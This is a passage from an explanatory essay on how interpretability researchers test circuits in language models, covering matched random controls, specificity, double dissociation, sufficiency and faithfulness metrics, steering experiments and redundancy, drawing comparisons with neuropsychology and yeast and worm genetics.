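| Chosen on the first 100 prompts | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Random, from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

A drop of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the 2,000 control sets, 1,000 in each of two controls, caused as large a drop. The p-value for each control is therefore (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.001, the lowest this procedure can give. The heads also ranked similarly on the two sets of prompts, with a correlation of 0.974.

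These are averages over heads that Huang removed one at a time, so they don't measure what the five do together. The list is also surprising. Four of the five are in the first two layers, and none is among the four Induction heads in the IOI circuit, although induction heads are known for continuing repeated sequences. Perhaps several induction heads can continue the sequence, so removing one changes little.

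Huang had already measured every head, so the control sets required no extra runs of the model. The experiment took just over three minutes on an ordinary processor, and a second run reproduced the saved results exactly. By contrast, researchers can't compare one lesion with 2,000 others in the same animal, or make the same lesion twice.

How well a control works depends on what it matches. Xu tested three models of similar size on several tasks, each time comparing a chosen set of heads with ten random sets from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, removing five chosen heads lowered accuracy by 69 points on a task of naming a later year, while removing random heads from the same layers had no effect. But when the task was to continue sequences such as the days of the week, the five heads that Xu's method chose in OLMo 1B were all in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points,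 and removing five other heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 on average. The model seems to need nearly all of its first layer just to process the input. A control that drew heads from any layer would have made the five chosen heads look far more distinctive than they are.

A single random control set can also mislead. In Xu's test of the S-Inhibition heads of OLMo 1B, removing the first control set raised accuracy on the IOI task by 5 points, but across ten sets, removal lowered it by an average of 6.6 points.

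The same kind of control works for connections. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models predict whether a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person or a thing. They measured faithfulness, which is 1 if the altered model favors a person as strongly as the intact model does, and 0 if it responds as if the sentence called for a thing. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing 20 random ones did no comparable damage.

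By the standard of matched controls, this is good evidence that the 20 connections are necessary. But one of the most important connections in these circuits leads into the first MLP block, which GPT-2 small also relies on heavily in the IOI task. Punzo and colleagues did not test whether removing the 20 connections would harm unrelated tasks, so their experiment cannot separate what the models need for this task from what they need for almost any sentence.

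### Specificity

To test whether the five heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted the damage that removing them did to addition from the damage it did to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets, and about 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger version, with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the heads chosen by the same procedure passed this test (p = 0.001).

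The five heads in GPT-2 small have a real effect on copying, but there is no good evidence that they are specific to it. In the first run, removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum in addition problems by about 0.27 nats. This comparison is hard to interpret because the model can't add, so the drop might mean only that it got worse at predicting that a number comes next. Huang claims that the effect exceeds matched controls, but explicitly does not claim that these heads "compute induction".

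Li and Subramani's experiment, mentioned earlier, was a much wider test of specificity. Besides IOI, it covered two-digit addition, Boolean logic, questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. The five models had between about 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, an automated method estimated how much patching each component would matter, and the top 10% formed that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these. They then measured

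necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

where the control set is a random selection from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and of MLP blocks. If a model scored 100% intact, 90% without the control set and 40% without the circuit, necessity would be 0.5. Leaving out the control would raise it to 0.6. The control does not match the layers, which Xu's results suggest it should.

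The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The same experiments were repeated with individual MLP neurons in place of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The table gives results for the two circuit discovery methods, EAP-IG first and then RelP.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
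| Share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7, 5.4 | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits of neurons are therefore specific to the task, but few of their neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks show the opposite pattern. Both kinds of circuit usually pass the necessity test. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

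The coarse circuits fail on specificity largely because they share so many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. The choice of method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared members divided by all members), while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

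There were two exceptions. The components found only in the addition circuit were fairly specific: removing them took away 95% of accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. This may be partly because the circuit leaves out attention heads, which perform much of the computation in this task. It could also be a ceiling effect, because all five models started at 100% and Li and Subramani measured only accuracy.

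### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have a stricter test of specificity. Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed it in 1955, as Davies recounts. Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes might be specifically visual, but the visual task might also just be easier to disrupt. Teuber proposed looking for damage elsewhere that impairs touch but spares sight. If the visual task were simply easier to disrupt, this second pattern should not occur. The two patterns together are called a double dissociation.

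Slonina and colleagues describe an example in cats. Cooling one part of the auditory cortex left the cats unable to tell apart sounds with different timing, but they could still locate sounds. Cooling another part left them unable to locate sounds, but they could still tell apart sounds with different timing.

Teuber called double dissociation "conclusive proof" of specific function, but later writers have been more cautious. In 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out that the conclusion does not follow logically. Davies argues that it is an inference to the best explanation, as in the rest of science, so its strength depends on how well other explanations do. There are several:

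- The two tasks may draw on one shared resource in different ways. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls the result a resource artefact. Suppose mild damage leaves a patient scoring 90% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while severe damage leaves another scoring 20% and 40%. Each patient is better at a different task, but a single damaged system could produce both patterns. The clue is that the second patient does worse on both.
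- The tasks may use the same system but depend more on different parts of it. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to get from the spelling of words to their meanings. Damaging one set of connections mainly harmed concrete words, and damaging another mainly harmed abstract words, although every word used both sets.
- The cases may be extremes that arose by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, produced apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attribute them to the tails of a bell curve.

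Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for revealing the structure of the mind, and that each case must be judged on its merits. Bullinaria defends more of the traditional inference. In very small networks, a single neuron can act as a module and produce misleading dissociations. But Bullinaria found that damage to larger networks without modules usually produced only one of the two patterns needed for a double dissociation, once the simulations controlled for how often each item occurred in training. Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology.

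Some of these problems are much easier to handle in a language model than in patients. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls studies of patients quasi-experimental, because researchers can't rule out differences that existed before the injury. In a model, researchers can make both lesions in the same network and choose their size. Comparing two lesions on the same task, as Li and Subramani did, also guards against resource artefacts, but only partly if the circuits differ in size.

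Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report the closest result to a double dissociation in language models, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons, replaced those neurons' activations, and measured accuracy on every other task. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

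| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Every lesion removed the same fraction of the model's neurons, so lesion size cannot explain why one domain was damaged more than another. The differences are also unlikely to be chance extremes, because Han and colleagues tested all 2,070 pairings of one task's neurons with another task rather than selecting striking cases. The type of error also depended on which neurons were removed. Removing language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but mostly spared reasoning, while removing physical reasoning neurons caused wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

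Han and colleagues conclude that the models have a modular organisation like the brain's. Plaut's network is a reason for some caution, because neurons that matter most to one domain may still belong to a system that all four domains use. Han and colleagues also show specificity only to broad domains, so we can infer little from their results about whether a circuit is specific to a single task such as IOI.

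## What does it take to show that a circuit is sufficient?

Removing a circuit can show that a model depends on it for a behaviour, but not that the circuit can produce that behaviour on its own. Researchers call a circuit sufficient based on three different kinds of experiment. In isolation experiments, they run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. In denoising experiments, they restore the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run. In steering experiments, they force a component or feature to be active and check whether the behaviour appears. The rest of the network contributes to the result in all three, but in different ways.

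| Experiment | Prompt | What the researcher changes | What the background still supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Clean | Ablates everything outside the circuit | Any information that the replacement values keep, and any components the study leaves alone |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Pastes in the circuit's activations from the clean run | Everything the clean run computed before those activations, and a working network around the circuit |
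| Steering | Any | Sets a component or feature to a chosen value | An intact network, including the later components that turn the signal into an answer |

### What the background contributes

To test the IOI circuit in isolation, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three different names. Those averages still reflect that the sentence calls for a name, and all the MLP blocks ran as usual. The circuit also specifies where each head operates, so they kept a Duplicate Token head running at the second "John" and ablated it at other tokens. They showed that 26 heads can choose between two names when the rest of the model already predicts that a name comes next.

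A sufficiency test can miss components that a circuit depends on if it ablates at only some positions. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied ESM2-8M, a small transformer that fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Proteins typically start with methionine, and the model usually predicts it when the first position is masked. They looked for the smallest set of components that could still make this prediction. When they ablated components only at the masked position, the core of the circuit was two attention heads. When they ablated components at every position, the most common result was three MLP blocks and the last attention layer. The MLP blocks help prepare information at a marker that precedes every sequence, and one of the two heads reads that information. Ablating only at the masked position left the marker intact, so the MLP blocks seemed unnecessary.

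Denoising leaves even more of the network running. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that clean activations pasted into a corrupted run can influence components outside the circuit, which may then carry the clean information to the output. Isolation avoids this if the researcher ablates every connection outside the circuit, because information about the prompt then has no other route to the output. Miller and colleagues also describe a test in which the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores the clean activations everywhere except in the circuit. If the behaviour returns, something outside the circuit can produce it. None of the seven earlier studies they compare had used this test to evaluate a circuit.

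An undated online guide, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency*, accepts either isolation or denoising as a test and suggests that a circuit should recover at least 70% of the behaviour. A component can restore the behaviour by itself just by carrying the result of an earlier computation, so the guide's claim that such a component must be doing the relevant computation directly is too strong. The neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example restores the answer only because its clean activation already reflects what an earlier head copied. At the extreme, pasting in the whole final residual stream restores every answer the model can give, whichever components computed it. The guide's warning that a sufficient circuit may not be specific to the task is better supported.

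### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues recognised that running a circuit alone would not be enough to validate it, so they proposed three criteria. F(X) is the average logit difference when only the components in X run normally and the rest are set to their average values. M is the full set of components, C is the circuit, K is any set of heads in the circuit, v is a single head, and \ means "without".

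- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every choice of K.
- Minimality: for every head v, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for at least one K that does not include v.

A faithful circuit performs about as well as the full model. A complete circuit also responds like the full model when the same heads are removed from both. In a minimal circuit, every head affects performance in at least some circumstances.

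Suppose a model has two identical chains of heads, and its logit difference is 3.5 when either or both are intact and 0 when neither is. A researcher who finds only one chain has a perfectly faithful circuit, because F(C) and F(M) are both 3.5. To test completeness, the researcher removes that whole chain, K, from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then scores 0, but the model still scores 3.5 because it has the other chain. This gap of 3.5 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

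The same example shows why the definition of minimality includes K. If the circuit contains both chains, removing one head has no effect because the other chain takes over, so both chains look superfluous. Removing the second chain first reveals that each head in the first one matters.

The IOI circuit did well on faithfulness. Its logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a recovery of 87%. For minimality, Wang and colleagues found a set K of other circuit heads for each head such that, once K was removed, also removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. That threshold is low, about 0.04, and some heads barely exceeded it.

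The circuit did worst on completeness. It has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets of heads, whole groups such as the Name Movers, and an automated search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random sets and whole groups produced small gaps, but the search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them.

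They also tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads, leaving out the Negative and Backup Name Movers, one Duplicate Token head and two Induction heads. Run alone, its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the published circuit's, perhaps because it omitted some heads that raise the logit difference and others that lower it, so the errors cancelled. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. For example, when the Name Movers are removed, the full model has Backup Name Movers to replace them, but the simpler circuit does not. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the less complete circuit.

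### How much the score depends on the method

The 87% figure also depends on several choices Wang and colleagues made in measuring it. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same circuit and varied those choices.

| Change to the measurement | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Take replacement activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
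| Ablate at every token position, not only at those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the average activations | Higher |
| Test only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

Made-up numbers show why the last change matters. Suppose that on one prompt the full model has a logit difference of 6 and the circuit has 4.2, or 70%. On another, the full model has 0.5 and the circuit has 1, or 200%. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.6 / 3.25, or 80%. Averaging the percentages gives 135%. Prompts on which the full model has little preference can dominate the average percentage because their denominators are small.

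The IOI circuit consists of specific connections at specific positions, so the fairest test seems to be to ablate all the other connections while respecting those positions. Under that test, the typical score was well over 100%, so the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Miller and colleagues think Wang's team would have been much less confident in the circuit if they had seen such scores, and might have included different connections.

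Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

They argue that these differences are more than measurement error, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so a sufficient circuit has to compute this as well as choose the name. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose the name.

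Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. Swapping in activations from another prompt of that length leaves this information unchanged, so the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing the connection removes the information. Earlier researchers had included this connection in the correct circuit and concluded that three automated methods failed to find that circuit. But those methods used or approximated swaps. When Miller and colleagues adapted them to test individual connections and also used swaps to define the correct circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

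### How researchers score circuits now

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, deals with part of this problem by fixing the models, tasks and corrupted prompts in advance. This makes scores comparable, though it cannot show that the chosen ablation is the right one. It defines faithfulness as

(circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a performance score, such as the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every connection ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

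Because a method can look good at one circuit size and bad at another, *MIB* scores each method's circuits at many sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that perform the task strongly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, the model's own score, so it increases whether a circuit does better or worse than the model. Suppose a method's circuits score 0.6 at one size and 1.4 at another, and the two sizes count equally. The average score is 1, which matches the model, but the average distance from the model is 0.4. CMD is the better measure for explaining what the model does, and CPR is better for finding the parts that help.

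Circuits that outperform the model are a problem. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 on garden-path sentences, which tempt a reader to misread their structure at first. The paper's explanation is that the circuit probably lacks many of the features that push the model's output the other way. Another circuit, in a different model, scored only 0.07. The paper also notes that researchers commonly count roughly the first quarter of a model's layers as part of the circuit without testing them, which makes high scores easier to reach.

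More recent work combines several checks. Punzo and colleagues, whose removal experiments are described above, used denoising to measure faithfulness and chose the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. This circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between about 7% and 13% in the other three models. Random circuits of the same size scored at least 85 percentage points lower. Repeating the search with different prompts produced nearly the same connections.

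They then tried the circuits on related tasks. Changing only the prompts, or only the kind of answer, gave mixed results. When they changed both, so that new sentences had to end with named people or things, the full models still got 84% to 94% right, but the circuits got between 5% and 52%. They had also found the circuits using only prompts that the model had already answered correctly with a clear preference, so the circuits are of little use in explaining why models fail. A circuit that passes all the checks on one set of prompts may be only part of what the model uses for the wider behaviour.

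An isolated circuit may also produce an answer in places where the full model would not. Jedryszek and Crook found that their isolated circuit predicted methionine at the start of a protein even more strongly than the full model did, but it also predicted methionine at 41% of masked positions inside the protein, compared with 0% for the full model. In the full model, other circuits outweigh the methionine signal at those positions. The isolated circuit would have passed a test that only looked at the first position.

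### More than one circuit can pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether meeting the usual criteria justifies calling a circuit "the circuit" for a behaviour. They trained a network to compute XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit.

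Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly when run alone. On average, there were 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. Across all the circuits, there were more than 45,000 such interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms:

- Check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true.
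- Check whether A is true without B, or B is true without A.

One study took two algorithms that a network might be using and searched for neurons whose activity matched the steps of each. An algorithm passed if changing those neurons always affected the output as the algorithm predicted. Both passed, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. The effects of interventions can therefore match a proposed algorithm's predictions every time without settling which algorithm the network uses.

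The XOR network was not unusual. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions did not reduce it further. They also found 3,209 valid circuits by searching only the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

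These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection, so many are probably close variants. The circuits also only had to pass a faithfulness test. A completeness test would reject some of them, because the full network would keep working after losing a circuit that has a substitute. Nobody has shown that the numbers are similar in language models, whose circuits have to match graded preferences on many different prompts. But language models have many more components, and researchers accept circuits that recover only 85% of a behaviour, both of which could let more circuits pass.

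Work on GPT-2 small gives at least a hint of the problem. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how the model completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They identified neurons that together favour years after the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisited the task with a newer method that describes the model's MLP computation in terms of learned features. Many of the features it found also favour large numbers, but some do so almost regardless of the year in the prompt, promoting 62 even when that year ends in 90. The two studies may describe the same computation in different units. They also chose their components differently, since Goodfire's researchers selected features from a single prompt.

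Whether a circuit must be the only possible explanation depends on what it is for. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation that reliably predicts or controls a model could be useful even if others exist. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. But a researcher who claims that a model uses one algorithm rather than another needs to rule out the alternatives. Choosing the smallest circuit does not always rule them out, since an alternative may have only one more neuron. The evidence usually supports only the claim that a circuit is sufficient under the test used. Punzo and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, concluding that they found a robust circuit, "but not *the* circuit for animacy".

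### Control and normal use

Steering is the closest network experiment to overexpression, and an experiment on the fruit fly gene *eyeless* shows what overexpression can prove. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched the gene on in parts of fly larvae that normally become wings, legs and antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse version of the gene also produced fly eyes, so the gene must start a process that the fly's own cells complete. The experiment shows that *eyeless* can trigger an eye on a leg, but flies don't normally use the gene this way. The evidence that it matters for normal eyes comes from flies that lack it.

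The network version usually targets learned features. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers extract by training a second network to re-express the model's activations using a few active units at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an earlier demonstration in which the AI company's researchers turned up a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and their model Claude 3 Sonnet began to talk about the bridge. This is good evidence of what the feature can make the model do, but the output doesn't show when the model normally uses the feature, or for what.

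Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by combining steering with inhibition. They used 30 million features to trace how another Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers particular prompts. The resulting diagrams describe an approximate copy of the model, so they are only hypotheses, which the researchers tested by intervening on the original. In the diagram for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to derive "Texas" and then "Austin", and also to use a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

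| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, the "say a capital" features hardly change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit the "capital" features | The "say a capital" features weaken and the "Texas" features hardly change |
| Inhibit the "say a capital" features | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Inhibit the "Texas" features and activate "California" features from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

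Substituting California for Texas gives the most convincing of these results, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin" but very few would make it say "Sacramento". The state features look like what geneticists call an instructive cause, since changing which state they represent changes the answer predictably. The "Texas" features were also active on the original prompt, so the evidence does not come from steering alone.

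Some of the other evidence has important limits. To inhibit a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which is more drastic than removing it. Their method also prevents an intervention from having indirect effects in the layers before a chosen point, so changes to features in those layers are bound to agree with the diagram. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. They chose their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects, which guards against fitting the explanation to the results. But the published cases are successes, and the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

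An intervention may also work only because it activates features more strongly than normal. In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then suppressed the features for opposites and activated those for synonyms. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language, but only when the synonym features were at least about four times as active as on a normal synonym prompt, and the main experiment used six times. Kupfermann and Weiss required a command neuron to produce its behaviour when fired in its normal pattern. By that standard, the experiment shows that intervening on these features can change the operation from opposites to synonyms, but not that the synonym features would be enough at their normal level of activity.

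The experiments on rhyming poems show most clearly that controlling a model's output with a feature doesn't prove the model normally uses that feature. Claude 3.5 Haiku often activates features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", at the end of one line and then writes the next line towards it. In the poem the researchers studied, the rhyme changed only when they steered those features at the line break, where the features are normally active. That is good evidence that the model was using them in that poem. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. Yet they had found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. If the two sets of poems were similar, injection must have worked in some poems that showed no sign of planning. Either the method missed the relevant features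 or the model doesn't always plan, and injecting more words can't show which.

The effect of steering depends on how later components respond to the added signal. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report early results suggesting that a feature's connections to later components predict whether it will steer the model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations, to influence whether the model refuses requests. They found that vectors from different methods acted through functionally interchangeable circuits when added at the same layer. So a vector's success shows that the later circuits can respond to it, but the model may never produce that vector itself. An added signal can even act through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary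 prompts.

A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. Jedryszek and Crook took the output of the head that writes the methionine signal and injected it into sequences of one repeated amino acid, where the model predicts that amino acid instead. Methionine did not return as the top prediction in any of them. The head does promote methionine, but the competing signals were too strong.

One way to study normal use is to change the prompt and leave the activations alone. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary the milk. The model then ranked the wrong name, here "John", above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual prompts. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate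 was 0.4%, so an extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the paper's account of the circuit does not cover.

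## What if several components can do the same job?

If removing a component changes nothing, the model may not use it for the task, or something else may be able to do the same job, which is called redundancy. In the simplest case, two components both do the job on every prompt, and either would be enough alone. Other backups become active only after damage, which makes them harder to study. Removing one component at a time can miss redundancy completely, because the behaviour fails only once every substitute is gone.

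### Three ways to combine two components

Suppose components A and B both feed an output that ranges from 0 to 1. On the clean prompt, both carry the right signal and the output is 1. On the corrupted prompt, neither does and the output is 0. The output could combine them in several ways, including these:

- OR gate: the output is 1 if A or B carries the signal.
- AND gate: the output is 1 only if both carry it.
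- Additive gate: each component that carries the signal adds 0.5.

The table shows how far the output falls from 1 under noising and how far it rises from 0 under denoising.

| | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise A alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Denoise B alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interaction I(A,B) | +1 | −1 | 0 |

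Noising A alone doesn't change the OR gate's output because B still carries the signal, and the same holds for noising B alone. A researcher who noised the components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Denoising has this problem with the AND gate instead, because restoring A doesn't restore the output while B is still corrupted.

The last row uses a formula that needs one extra experiment, removing both components together:

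I(A,B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

The interaction between A and B is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. It measures how much more A matters once B is gone. In the OR gate, removing A matters only if B is already gone, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. In the AND gate, the output has already failed without B, so removing A as well does no further harm, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

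Heimersheim and Nanda work through the OR and AND cases and conclude that noising and denoising support different claims. If noising a component breaks the behaviour, the component is part of the circuit. If denoising some components restores the behaviour, they form a cross-section of the circuit, meaning they supply everything the later parts need. Neither result implies the other. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring two connections is enough to recover the answer, but three must stay clean to preserve it when everything else is noised.

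A chain has the same interaction as an AND gate. If A feeds B and B feeds the output, noising either one breaks the behaviour and noising both does no more damage, so the interaction is −1. But unlike in an AND gate, denoising A alone restores the output, because B recomputes its signal from A. Comparing noising with denoising can therefore distinguish a pure chain from an AND gate. Many real components are probably between the two, since they read from both an earlier component and other sources.

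### Synthetic lethality and epistasis

Geneticists face the same problem on a large scale. About 83% of the genes in budding yeast are nonessential, meaning the cell survives losing any one of them (Towlson and Barabási, 2020, *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*). Some of these genes may do jobs that a yeast cell does not need in the laboratory. Others have substitutes, which geneticists can find by deleting two genes at once. If the cell survives either deletion alone but dies from both, as one would expect from an OR gate, the pair is called synthetic lethal.

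Both copies of a duplicated gene may still do the original job, but genes that don't resemble each other can also back each other up. *Chemical Genetics*, a review of yeast research, describes how genes in separate, parallel pathways can support the same process, so that losing both severely impairs it.

Synthetic lethality is an extreme case of epistasis, also called genetic interaction, in which the effect of two mutations together differs from what their separate effects predict. Geneticists usually measure how well the cell grows, while the formula above measures loss, so a "negative" genetic interaction, in which the double mutant does worse than expected, corresponds to a positive I. *Analysing the yeast complexome* describes a global interaction map that covers most of the roughly 18 million possible gene pairs in yeast. The map contains about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive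 interactions, which together make up roughly 5% of all possible pairs. Positive interactions often occur among genes in the same pathway, much as a chain of components gives a negative I.

Whether two genes interact also depends on what the geneticist expects of the double mutant. *Genetic interaction analysis comes to the diploid human pathogen Candida albicans* uses a multiplicative rule. If each deletion leaves a cell growing at 80% of its normal rate, this rule predicts 64% for the double mutant (0.8 × 0.8). The additive rule predicts 60%, so a double mutant growing at 64% would count as a small interaction under that rule, even though it matches the multiplicative prediction.

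In networks too, whether two components look redundant can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4 and two components contribute 2 each. Removing one leaves 2 and removing both leaves 0, so there is no interaction. If only two answers are possible, these logit differences give probabilities of about 98%, 88% and 50%. Removing one component lowers the probability by 10 percentage points and removing both lowers it by 48, so the pair now has an interaction of +28 points and looks partly redundant. Logit differences are usually the better choice because they are close to a linear function of the residual stream.

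### Groups of three or more

Testing components in pairs is not always enough. The roundworm *C. elegans* provides some of the best examples, because its nervous system is small and researchers have mapped most of its connections. Towlson and Barabási describe an experiment in which worms lost the ability to move backwards when two classes of neurons, AVA and AVD, were both removed, but not when either class was removed alone. In another, destroying four classes of sensory neurons together made larvae enter a hardy dormant form whatever their surroundings, but destroying fewer of the four did not.

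Such experiments are laborious, so researchers have mostly used a specific hypothesis to choose which neurons to destroy. Towlson and Barabási instead used the worm's wiring diagram to predict the result of removing every pair and triplet from 279 neurons. For each set, they calculated how many of the 95 muscles along the body the worm could still control independently in response to a gentle touch, compared with 89 for an intact worm.

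| Neurons removed | Sets tested | Sets predicted to reduce control | Of these, sets in which every smaller set is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 279 | 20 | not applicable |
| Two | 38,781 | 5,428 | 57 |
| Three | 3,580,779 | 732,952 | 46 |

Nearly all the harmful pairs and triplets contain a neuron that is already essential by itself. Of the 46 new triplets, 20 come from one group of six neurons, which provide the only connections to four muscles near the front of the body. Removing one or two of the six leaves at least four signals for the four muscles. Removing any three leaves only three signals, so the worm loses independent control of one muscle. Removing these neurons singly and in pairs would therefore show no effects and give an interaction of zero for every pair, the same result as if the neurons did nothing.

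These predictions come from a simplified model and have not been confirmed in living worms. For 30 of the 57 pairs, the wiring data for at least one neuron are partial or missing. Losing separate control of one muscle might also be hard to see in a moving worm. The model counts only whole muscles gained or lost, which may be one reason it finds so few harmful combinations. In yeast, where geneticists can measure small changes in growth, harmful pairs outnumber essential genes by about a thousand to one.

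### Sorting the gates in a language model

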